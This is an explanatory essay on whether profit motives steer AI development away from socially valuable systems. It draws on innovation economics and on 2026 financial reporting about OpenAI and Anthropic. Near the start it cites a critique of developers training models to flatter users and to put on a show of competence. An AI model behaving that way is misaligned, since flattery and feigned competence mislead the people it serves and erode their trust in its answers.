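# Does the pursuit of commercial return pull AI development away from the most useful systems?

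## The argument and what "useful" means in it

Private companies build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, with money from investors, customers and, at some companies, advertisers. Some critics argue that this funding also determines what the systems learn to do. They say a company will build a capability (something an AI system can do, such as repairing software or explaining a diagnosis) if it expects it to bring in revenue, and will tend to pass over one that would mainly help people who can't pay. In their view, the resulting AI makes plenty of money but does less good than the same effort could have done.

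*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that market incentives steer the technology, and criticizes developers for training models to please users with flattery and a show of competence. Karen Panetta, an engineering professor at Tufts University, gave Quartz the more concrete example of assistive pets for people with Alzheimer's disease. She thinks the technology largely exists but the investment doesn't, because products for these patients are hard to pitch to venture capitalists. Both are opinions backed by examples, and testing them requires breaking the argument into separate claims.

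### Five premises

1. Private return and social value can diverge. Private return is what a developer and its investors earn from a system, through revenue or a rise in the company's value. Social value is the total benefit of a system to everyone, less the harm it does to anyone, whether or not money changes hands.
2. Investors' expectations shape what developers build.
3. Advertising and engagement (how often and how long people use a product) reward something other than benefit to the user.
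4. Benchmark scores carry these pressures into research, and a high score differs from usefulness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems.
5. Developers therefore neglect valuable behaviours that no score rewards.

The argument depends on premise 1. If the most profitable system were always the most beneficial one, investors could make every decision without leaving anyone worse off. Economists have models of when the two differ. Premises 2 and 3 describe separate pressures, and a company can feel one without the other. The worry about advertising has a precedent. O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* describes how the big internet platforms won their users with better algorithms and later, under financial pressure, gave those users' preferences less weight.

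Premise 4 is there because many of the people who choose research problems never look at a company's finances. Klinova, in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, argued that even researchers who work only in industry respond to the field's norms and its accepted ways of measuring progress, as well as to profit. This helps the critics because it explains how a score can steer people who have no interest in money. It also weakens their case, because if researchers chase scores out of habit or pride, commercial return may not be the cause.

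### How developers make a model, and where they choose

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes the stages of developing a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds a model an enormous amount of text, and the model learns to predict how the text continues. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task.

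Post-training then prepares the model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward can come from people, who mark the answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, web access and filters.

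Pre-training leaves the least room for a commercial aim, because models learn a little of everything from text across the internet. This includes emergent behaviours, which no one set as a training goal. The choice of text still matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models do worse in languages that are rarer in their training data.

Reinforcement learning requires a developer to commit to specific goals, because someone must write each task and decide what counts as success. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that sell them such tasks. A typical product is a copy of Excel with an instruction to build a table of revenue by region, plus a program that compares the result with a reference answer. Several interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. The first tasks were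 in mathematics and coding, but the growth is now in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder attributed this to AI companies going for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

The founder sells these tasks and was predicting a boom in them, so the remark should be treated with some caution. It does identify two separate filters, though, which are whether a task can be scored and whether it has enough paying customers. Comforting a frightened patient is valuable but hard to score, while translation into a small language is easier to score but has few paying customers. Code passes both filters. Mathematics is hard to explain by revenue alone, because it came at the very start with no large market of its own, but it did have answers that a computer could check.

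### Who pays

Investors have covered the gap between what AI costs and what it earns. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Between its first commercial sales in 2023 and June 2026, Anthropic earned about $21 billion and had raised $141 billion, according to figures that Rijo (2026) drew from its prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Investors who accept those terms are buying a share of future sales. The balance is shifting, since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

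Businesses are the largest customers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that they bring in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that five customers accounted for about a quarter of the company's revenue. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers passed half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

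Individual subscribers matter less than the size of ChatGPT's audience suggests. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users but only 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Bloomberg. Someone else has to pay for the other 1.1 billion, and advertisers are one candidate. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast. Anthropic sells no advertising, so the part of premise 3 about advertisers can't explain much about Claude.

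On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main measure is now "time-discounted revenue", meaning future sales converted into their value today, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, quotes the passage most relevant to the critics' argument, in which Brockman said OpenAI will sometimes build for those "who can pay for a new capability" before it can serve everyone. He is keeping the free and cheap versions, so the passage describes a delay of unspecified length for other users. He also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*.

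### Four senses of "useful"

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether AI is becoming more useful, because "useful" has at least four meanings here.

"Useful" can mean whatever people will pay for, which revenue measures directly. It can also mean consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Someone who would have given $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 is $30 better off. A third meaning is social value, which includes externalities, the harms and benefits to people who are not party to the sale. Finally, it can mean value for later discoveries, because ideas and tools can end up serving a purpose other than their first one. Biologists call this exaptation when it happens to a trait.

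Three invented products show how far these can disagree.

| | What people will pay for | Consumer surplus | Social value after externalities | Value for later discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free translation tool for people who cannot pay | Nothing | Large, but small if measured in money | Large | Probably modest |
| Companion app that its users pay for and later regret | A lot | Positive at purchase, negative in hindsight | Negative if the regret outweighs the comfort | Probably little |
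| Research tool with no buyers yet | Nothing | None so far | None so far | Anywhere from nothing to enormous |

A family that uses the translation tool in a hospital pays nothing, so the tool's entire worth to them is surplus. But economists commonly measure worth by the most a person would pay, and people without money would pay very little for anything. By this measure, a small convenience for a rich user can count for more than a poor user's conversation with a surgeon. The surgeon also benefits from the tool, and the next patient may too. Commercial companies already supply something similar, since anyone can ask a free chatbot to translate. But chatbots are weaker in rarer languages, so some of the people who most need the help probably get the worst version of it.

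A user's opinion of the companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, can change over time. On the day of purchase, the user expects it to be worth more than the fee. A year later, the same person would rather have the money and the evenings back. This harm isn't strictly an externality, because the user was party to the sale, but social value counts harm to anyone, including buyers. Friends who see less of the user do bear an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show patterns of more loneliness and less social contact. An app could leave that minority worse off and still do good on balance.

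The research tool scores zero on every measure of present usefulness. Klinova retells a story from Raj Reddy, a prominent computer scientist, who was at Stanford's AI laboratory in 1966 while colleagues there tried to work out the structure of molecules by computer. Reddy wondered why they didn't take up "a real AI problem like chess or language or robotics". By 1988 he was telling the story as an example of his own mistake, along with a long list of applications in other fields. A company that ranks projects by discounted revenue has a reason to make the same mistake deliberately: at a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 that arrives in ten years counts as about $39 today, and as nothing if a different company collects it. 凤凰网 reported that Brockman did make an exception for long-term work such as drug development. But most tools without buyers lack them because the tools aren't much good,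 and nobody can reliably identify the exceptions in advance, so a critic who relied on this sense of "useful" alone could defend any project.

If "useful" means what people will pay for, the critics are wrong almost by definition, because a company that pursues revenue is also pursuing usefulness. Some official goals come close to that definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, point out that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work", and that its agreement with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. They doubt that such a target leads to the most useful products. The critics have a case only if usefulness means social value, including the value of later discoveries, which is much harder to measure than revenue. Social value also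 depends on the buyer as well as the developer. The essay on Schneier on Security describes a hypothetical AI assistant whose same capability could give a doctor more time with each patient, or let managers give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four doctors.

### The missing comparison

The claim that commercial return "pulls" AI away from the most useful systems depends on a comparison with some alternative, which critics often leave unstated. Klinova observes that it can be misleading to compare a new technology with the world before it, because this ignores what the same people could have built instead. Showing that a chatbot is beneficial or harmful therefore doesn't settle whether the critics are right.

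One possible alternative is to keep the companies but change the rules of their market. An essay on Schneier on Security lists some options: make AI developers pay the energy and environmental costs of their work, enforce antitrust law strongly, and extend directors' duties beyond the majority shareholders. Public funding is a second alternative. The same essay gives the example of Switzerland's Apertus, a model that public institutions built on existing public computers, with data cleared for the purpose. Academic research is a third, though it is less separate from industry than it looks. Reddy's contempt for chemistry developed in a university, and *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a sociological account of the field, describes the interests of universities and industry in AI as deeply entangled for a long time.

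The comparison also has to separate the direction of innovation, meaning how research effort is divided among possible technologies, from the total amount of effort. A public programme might have ten research teams, six of them on the most valuable problems, while a commercial industry has a hundred teams, twenty of them on those problems. The industry's direction is far worse, at 20% against 60%, but it has more than three times as many teams on the most valuable problems. Since a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the real situation could resemble this. A critic can fairly reply that the industry's teams should be better divided, but that objection concerns only direction and assumes the money would stay if they were.

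Critics also differ in how much they claim. The strong claim is that AI development is mostly going in the wrong direction. The journalist Karen Hao comes close to this view in a discussion reported by INSEAD Knowledge. She doubts that an all-out effort to scale up general-purpose models will solve the problems its backers promise to solve, and she prefers models for specific tasks, though a company could build those for profit too. The weak claim is that the world would gain if someone moved the next research team or the next million dollars from the most profitable project to a more beneficial one, even if most existing work is worthwhile.

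Large benefits from a commercial coding assistant count heavily against the strong claim but not against the weak one, because there may still be a better use for the next team. If Panetta's robotic pets are as good an investment for society as Panetta believes, they support the weak claim but fall far short of establishing the strong one. Almost any system of funding, including universities and governments, would fail the weak test somewhere. The weak claim is therefore easy to grant, but it is not very informative until someone estimates how strongly commercial return pulls development away from the most useful systems.

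## Why profit and social value can point research in different directions

Economists asked whether private return and social value diverge (premise 1) long before the AI industry existed. They generally start from the observation that inventors respond to money. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959), a review of existing research, stressed that expected profit strongly motivates invention. If so, the direction of research depends on how much of an invention's value the inventor can turn into profit.

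### The value an inventor can't collect

Economists call a company's ability to capture the value of its inventions appropriability. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why it is never complete. An invention is mostly information, which costs much less to copy than to discover. A company that uses the information in a product reveals part of it, and employees take more of it with them when they change jobs. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

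Patents let discoverers collect some of the value of their discoveries, but not all of it. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, every inventor who got the idea of testing related metals, and everyone who benefited from what those inventors found. No patent office could track all of these benefits. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that the social return to innovation is about twice the private return.

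The result is too little research overall. Suppose a project costs $50 million and would be worth $100 million to society, but the company could capture only 40% of that value. It would earn $40 million, so it doesn't go ahead, and society misses out on a net gain of $50 million. But as long as the company captures the same 40% of every project's value, profit still puts projects in the right order. A second project with the same cost and a value of $150 million would earn the company $60 million, so the company chooses the better of the two.

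A company can rank projects in the wrong order when the share of value it keeps differs between fields. If it could keep 60% of the first project's $100 million value but only 20% of the second's $150 million, it would earn $60 million from the first and $30 million from the second, and would pick the less valuable one. A general subsidy for research would not change that order. The critics therefore have to show that inventors lose a larger share of the value they create in some fields than in others, not just that they lose some of it.

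One of Arrow's two reasons to expect this is that basic research mainly serves as an input to other research, which makes it especially hard to charge for. A company often profits from it only if it can stop others from using the result, and this slows everyone else down. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, an essay that looks back on Nelson's other 1959 paper, adds that the range of inventions a basic result makes possible is unpredictable but often large. It also corrects the early theory, because some basic results turned out to be patentable, which has caused problems of its own.

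Arrow's other reason was his tentative conclusion that the market is biased against major inventions. Suppose the companies in a competitive industry make a product for $10, and an invention cuts the cost to $9. The inventor can charge them a royalty of $1 per unit, which leaves the price at $10 and gives the inventor the entire saving. If the invention cuts the cost to $2, the inventor may do best with a royalty of $5, because a price of $7 attracts many more buyers. Existing customers then save $3 per unit, and the inventor gets none of that saving.

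The argument about basic research applies easily to AI, because rivals can use published work on how models learn without paying for it. It is much less clear that a company captures a smaller share of the value of a medical assistant than of a coding assistant, and we can't determine this from Arrow's theory.

### Two technologies and a fixed number of scientists

Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that supplements work. Acemoglu (2023) uses this comparison in *Distorted Innovation* to introduce a general model of how research goes in the wrong direction.

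The model has two technologies that do similar jobs, such as petrol and electric engines, and a fixed number of scientists. Each scientist chooses one technology, invents a machine for it and earns the profit from selling that machine. The profit depends on how many machines people buy and on the markup, the percentage by which the price exceeds the production cost. Scientists switch to whichever technology pays better. As a technology improves, its output gets cheaper, so further improvements earn less. Scientists stop switching when both technologies pay the same.

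Path dependence works against this balance. Past discoveries in a field make the next one easier, so the field that is ahead tends to attract more scientists. If this effect is strong enough, every scientist ends up working on the same technology.

Acemoglu compares this outcome with the choice of an imaginary planner, who assigns the scientists to maximize social value but can't change any prices. The two outcomes can differ for five reasons.

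Externalities are the most familiar reason profit and social value diverge. If nobody pays for the damage from carbon emissions, engines that burn fuel look more profitable than they should, and too many scientists work on them. Markups have a similar effect, because a high markup makes a technology attractive to scientists even if it isn't especially valuable to anyone else. Acemoglu's example is the melanoma drug Yervoy, which cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months.

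Fashion can also distort researchers' choices, because some kinds of work bring more prestige than others. A society may also care about a technology's distributional effects, such as making some people richer and others poorer, even though the inventor's income doesn't depend on them. The last reason is coordination failure, where companies all stay with an inferior approach, or underinvest in alternatives that might be needed later, because none of them gains by moving alone.

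Acemoglu measures only externalities and markups, and the model gives a formula for their effect:

best ratio ÷ market ratio = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^k

The "ratio" is how advanced technology 2 is relative to technology 1. μ is a technology's markup, and τ is the harm it does to outsiders as a share of the value it adds. A result of 1 means the market produces the right ratio, and a result of 0.5 means the market's ratio is twice what it should be. The exponent k equals σ/(1 − δσ), where σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one technology for the other and δ measures path dependence. When both are large, a small difference in incentives produces a large difference in research.

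### Estimates for automation, health care and energy

The model depends on scientists pursuing more profitable research, and there is good evidence that they do. Acemoglu describes a study which found that clinical trials of certain vaccines became 2.5 times as likely after American policy changes enlarged the market for them. Another study found that when a naval blockade cut off Britain's supply of American cotton during the American Civil War, British inventors patented many more machines for spinning Indian cotton, while patents for weaving didn't rise. Medical research also responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones, which is the finding closest to the critics' complaint about people who can't pay.

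Acemoglu reanalysed data from three earlier studies to estimate how far the market's direction of research is from the best one. The table gives the main results for five-year periods.

| Field | Technology with too much research | Source of the distortion | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Estimated welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Automation, compared with other technologies | Harm to workers of 7% | 0.82 | 1% of consumption |
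| Health care | Cures, compared with prevention | Markups of 170% on cures and 46% on prevention | 0.43 | 6% of health care consumption |
| Energy | Fossil fuels, compared with clean energy | Climate damage of 13%, within the US only | 0.44 | 3% of consumption |

For automation, Acemoglu used patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Ageing countries run short of manual workers, so they have more use for automation. He estimated σ and δ from how patents responded to ageing, which makes k about 2.8. The estimate of harm is based on the finding that people who lose their jobs typically end up with wages about 15% lower, which means that the old job was worth more to them than the alternatives. With equal markups, the formula reduces to 0.93 to the power of 2.8, or 0.82.

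The 7% figure looks much too high, though. In *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu gets it by multiplying the 15% wage loss by the effect of robots on employment, which he calculates as 0.39 × 0.73 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.45. This would mean that 10% more robots eliminate about 4.5% of all jobs, even though there was less than one robot per thousand workers at the time. The 0.39 is probably in percentage points, while the 0.63, the share of the population in work, is a fraction. If so, the harm is 0.07% instead of 7%, the ratio is about 0.998, and this distortion nearly disappears. Automation could still harm workers in ways the calculation leaves out, but the estimate only weakly supports the claim that automation gets too much research.

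The health care estimate has a different weakness. Acemoglu had no data that sorted medical research into prevention and cure, so he took σ and δ from the way research articles on 279 diseases responded to the burden of each disease. He took the markups from the accounts of listed companies and calls them "simply suggestive". As an alternative, he compared 71 medical technologies by the years of healthy life they brought per dollar. Prevention brought about 60% more, which gives a ratio of 0.58. This distorts research less than the markups do, but the estimated welfare loss is larger, at 18%.

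Energy is the most convincing case, because nobody seriously disputes the direction of the externality and economists have spent years measuring its size. Acemoglu used car patents from 3,412 companies to study how they responded to fuel prices. The best ratio is 0.44 when only the damage that emissions do within the United States is counted, at about $26 a tonne of carbon dioxide. Counting damage worldwide, at $185 a tonne, lowers the ratio to almost zero, which means the planner would almost stop research on fossil-fuel technology.

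None of these three estimates is about AI. The automation data end in 2015 and the job losses come from industrial robots, so applying the result to language models would be an extrapolation even if the arithmetic were right. Acemoglu does discuss AI directly, as an example of fashion in research. He says that many researchers most admire systems that match human performance, which draws effort towards replacing workers and away from tools that help them. He also blames the influence of dominant companies and research approaches from the 1950s and 1960s. He doesn't estimate the size of these effects, and he leaves the question of whether the bias exists in practice to future research. Researchers can follow a fashion like this without thinking about money, just as they can pursue benchmark scores.

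### When everyone works on the same problem

The arguments so far depend on a gap between what an innovator earns and what society gains. Hopenhayn and Squintani model a market without that gap, where innovators earn the full social value of whatever they discover. Research in their model still goes in the wrong direction, because too many researchers work on the "hot" problems, those with the highest expected return.

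They explain the idea with an example of two researchers and two problems. Suppose, for illustration, that one researcher working alone has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem, and two working separately on the same problem have a 0.75 chance between them. Solving the first problem is worth 1.6 and the second is worth 1. Whoever solves a problem first gets its entire value.

If both researchers work on the first problem, its expected value is 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, and each can expect half, or 0.6. Switching to the second would give either of them only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so neither switches. But if they split up, the total expected value would be 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. A researcher who joins the first problem instead of taking the second gains 0.1, while the other researcher's expected reward drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The newcomer's reward comes partly from raising the chance that the problem is solved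 and partly from the chance of solving it before the other researcher, and only the first of these benefits society.

To derive the range of values for which this happens, we can call the first problem's value *v* and keep the second's at 1.

- Both researchers choose the first problem if half of 0.75*v* is more than 0.5, so if *v* is above 4/3.
- Society benefits from having both there only if the second researcher's contribution, (0.75 − 0.5)*v*, is more than 0.5, so if *v* is above 2.

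When the first problem's value is between 4/3 and 2, market incentives lead both researchers to work on it, although they should split up. Below 4/3 they split up on their own, and above 2 the first problem is valuable enough to justify the duplication. The waste is greatest just above 4/3, where the pair produce a value of about 1 instead of 1.17, a loss of one seventh.

Crowding is worse when research continues over time. An unsolved problem remains available, so a planner can leave a valuable one for later and assign some researchers to other problems first. Competitors can't wait, because someone else would solve it before them. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two problems, worth 3 and 1, where one researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem and two have a 1/2 chance between them. Over one round, the expected total is 1.5 whether or not the researchers split up. Over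 two rounds, it is about 2.55 if they start on different problems and 2.5 if they both start on the more valuable one, but competition still leads them to choose the same problem first.

The losses in this example are small, but they can be huge in the full model, which has many researchers and a steady supply of new problems. Using published estimates of what patents are worth, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that the market might achieve only 17% to 28% of the best possible value, depending on how much it costs to move a researcher to a new problem. They call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and it is sensitive to the assumptions. In a version where researchers never move on to new problems, the best allocation beats the market by at most 20%. If researchers can move at no cost and don't get in each other's way, the market's allocation is the best possible.

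The model isn't about AI, and it only partly fits the race among several companies to build the best coding assistant. In the model, solving a problem for the second time is worth nothing, whereas a second coding assistant is worth quite a lot because it may suit some users better and the competition keeps prices down. Crowding is therefore probably less wasteful in products than in basic discoveries, where a second team may only confirm what the first has published.

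The result doesn't depend on profit either. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that scientific prizes and academic careers may make the crowding worse, because they reward whoever is first to a famous breakthrough. Stronger patents don't help, since they protect solutions, while the crowding happens because nobody owns the unsolved problems. A research manager in charge of both researchers would assign them to different problems.

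### Research that takes a long time to pay

Companies might also avoid research that takes too long to pay off. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the projects that companies never started. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) addressed this problem in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* by studying cancer drugs. A company usually has to show that a new drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer for patients who would have lived a long time anyway.

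A private company paid for a prostate cancer trial that tested a treatment for patients whose cancer had spread, most of whom had only a few years to live. That trial took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute, a public body, paid for a trial of a treatment for early-stage prostate cancer, which took 18 years.

Companies have two reasons to prefer shorter trials. They may be more impatient than society as a whole, and a patent's term usually starts when they file, often long before they can sell anything. A US patent lasts 20 years, so an 18-year trial uses up nearly all of it.

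The pattern holds across cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survived for five years, were eligible for nearly 12,000 trials. Patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long, were eligible for about 6,000. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

A lack of good ideas for treating early cancer is unlikely to be the main reason it gets fewer trials. Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept a quicker sign of success than survival, and found that longer survival didn't go with fewer trials. They also found that both private and public trials became rarer as survival times grew, but the drop was steeper for private trials. This comparison matters most for premise 1, because a sensible planner would also prefer quick results, so only the extra reluctance of private companies counts as a distortion.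 The comparison is less certain because the sponsor was missing for about half of the trials.

Budish and colleagues also estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long delays. That is the total loss from the delays, so the part due to private impatience or patents must be smaller.

Most AI products, such as chatbots, don't need an 18-year trial before they go on sale, so the patent part of the explanation barely applies to them. AI for medicine is an exception, since it may need the same long trials as any other treatment. Companies' impatience could matter more, since OpenAI now measures itself by time-discounted revenue, but impatience distorts research only to the extent that it exceeds society's own.

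### The objection that governments pick winners badly

Even if markets send research in the wrong direction, governments may do worse. Acemoglu cites reviews that describe many failed government attempts to "pick winners" by choosing promising companies or technologies in advance. He also cites research showing that recent Chinese industrial policy failed to make companies more productive, and that top-down incentives distorted the direction of research in Chinese universities. The science writer Matt Ridley goes further, arguing that innovation happens in small, cumulative steps, and that governments inevitably disrupt this process when they try to steer it.

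The economist C. J. Hitch described one way this happens in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, the army flew them, and the best one won a production contract. When prototypes became too expensive, the air force chose from drawings instead. This gave companies a strong incentive to promise too much, and the air force tended to believe the most optimistic of them. Once it had chosen a company, it had no competitor to turn to. Arrow, who wanted public money for research, also reported Hitch's view that governments avoid risky inventions and centralize too much.

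Acemoglu accepts much of this. He thinks private companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, and doesn't want officials to guess which technology will succeed. But he argues that some distortions can be corrected without guessing. If emissions cause $185 of damage a tonne, a government can subsidize clean research accordingly and let companies find out whether batteries or hydrogen work better. Officials can also correct for differences in markups, which they can estimate from company accounts without medical expertise. This is why he measured externalities and markups and left the other three distortions aside. He concedes that companies would lobby over any such policy, and that the effect on politics is an open question.

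The reply works well for energy but is harder to apply to AI. Some of AI's externalities may be measurable, including its energy use and the lost wages of people whose jobs it replaces, and a government could tax or subsidize those without choosing between models. But the distortion Acemoglu attributes to AI research is fashion, and he says it is difficult to tell whether an untried approach would do better or whether enthusiasm for a popular one is just a fad. Crowding poses a similar problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing less profitable lines of research, as governments already do for drugs against rare diseases, but someone would have to decide which unprofitable lines of AI research to fund, which is very close to picking winners.

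## How investors' expectations reach the choice of what to build

The scientists in Acemoglu's model choose the most profitable technology and collect the profit themselves. In an AI company, by contrast, investors put in money because they expect future sales, executives divide staff and computing power among projects, and researchers work with what they get. Investors' expectations can shape what developers build (premise 2) only if the company needs their money and its executives change their priorities to get it.

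### How much OpenAI and Anthropic need investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI's was far larger. Anthropic's figures come from its own filing, which Nolan (2026) summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until 2027, so its figures come from press reports. The revenue figure is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the loss figure is from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

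| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating costs | About $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, it reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion to investors, which would lower the ratio to about $2.10. On either measure, OpenAI would have to cut its spending by more than half for its sales to cover it.

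Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. MarketWatch reported in *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) that the company had $33.2 billion in revenue and spent $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. More than half of the spending went on computing, and revenue covered that but not all the other costs.

Anthropic needs investors mainly because it has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027. At the third quarter's rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it is in no immediate danger, but it can't meet the later payments unless its sales keep growing or investors provide more.

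Investors have so far kept funding AI developers. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but Landymore cites a report that it has since struggled to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering its target.

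The revenue Anthropic can show investors comes mainly from large businesses. The research firm Sacra calculates that 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of the company's revenue over twelve months, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. On average, a large customer paid about $2.2 million and a small one about $230. At those averages, an executive who wants to protect revenue would do better to keep one large customer than 9,000 small ones.

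Coding is a large part of this business. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was the biggest cause of the company's growth. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. That figure excludes programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools, so coding's full share of revenue is larger.

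Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. A program that works on a company's software for hours uses far more tokens than a person who asks about a rash. Anthropic therefore earns more from the long automated job, even if the answer about the rash was worth more to the person who asked than the software work was to the company.

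### What investors expect in return

When Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026, investors valued the company at $965 billion. PitchBook (2026) calculated that, to justify that price, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and would have to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of serving customers. That much revenue is five to seven times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the new shareholders presumably expect even more.

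Targets this large make small markets unattractive. A product with sales of $500 million a year would be a great success for most start-ups, but it would supply less than 0.2% of the revenue that Anthropic's investors expected. An executive has little reason to assign a research team to such a product, even if its users would gain many times what they paid. This problem is separate from whether customers can pay.

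General-purpose models weaken this filter, because a company doesn't need a separate team for each use. Someone with a rare disease can ask the same chatbot as everyone else, and a start-up can pay to use the model in a specialized product. The problem is more serious when a product needs its own hardware or training data, as translation into rarer languages and Panetta's robotic pets do.

Investors began to doubt these forecasts in the autumn of 2026, and shares tied to AI fell sharply. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off. They also thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow the construction of data centres.

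They had more specific doubts about OpenAI. In October it reported annualized revenue, an estimate of a year's sales based on recent ones, of about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier, according to Landymore. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, which insiders blamed on the disappointing debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI responded by pointing to its growing advertising business and new commercial opportunities in cybersecurity.

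This is some evidence for premise 2, because it indicates which products OpenAI thinks will reassure investors. But investors were also responding to customers, who didn't increase their spending after GPT-6.2 came out. Revenue stayed flat, and the company found it harder to raise money. This kind of pressure gives a developer a reason to make a better model.

Investors preferred Anthropic, which lost less than OpenAI and sold more to businesses, rather than turning against AI companies in general. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares finished their first day 17% above the offer price while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. If OpenAI's executives respond to this preference, they will put more effort into products for businesses, which already account for more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

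### The "code red" at OpenAI

On December 1, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Code red was the highest of the company's three levels of urgency, and OpenAI had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality.

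Altman urgently wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personalized and able to handle a wider range of questions. OpenAI temporarily moved staff between teams and held daily calls about the work, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, which relays a report in The Wall Street Journal. The Journal later reported that Altman also asked for better use of "user signals", meaning data on how people respond to the chatbot.

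To free up staff, Altman delayed three sets of projects:

- advertising
- AI agents for health and for shopping
- a personal assistant called Pulse

Advertising and shopping agents had the most obvious commercial purpose. Health agents might also have brought in money, but they had an unusually strong claim to social value. Altman put the company's main product ahead of everything else, so he wasn't simply choosing between revenue and social benefit.

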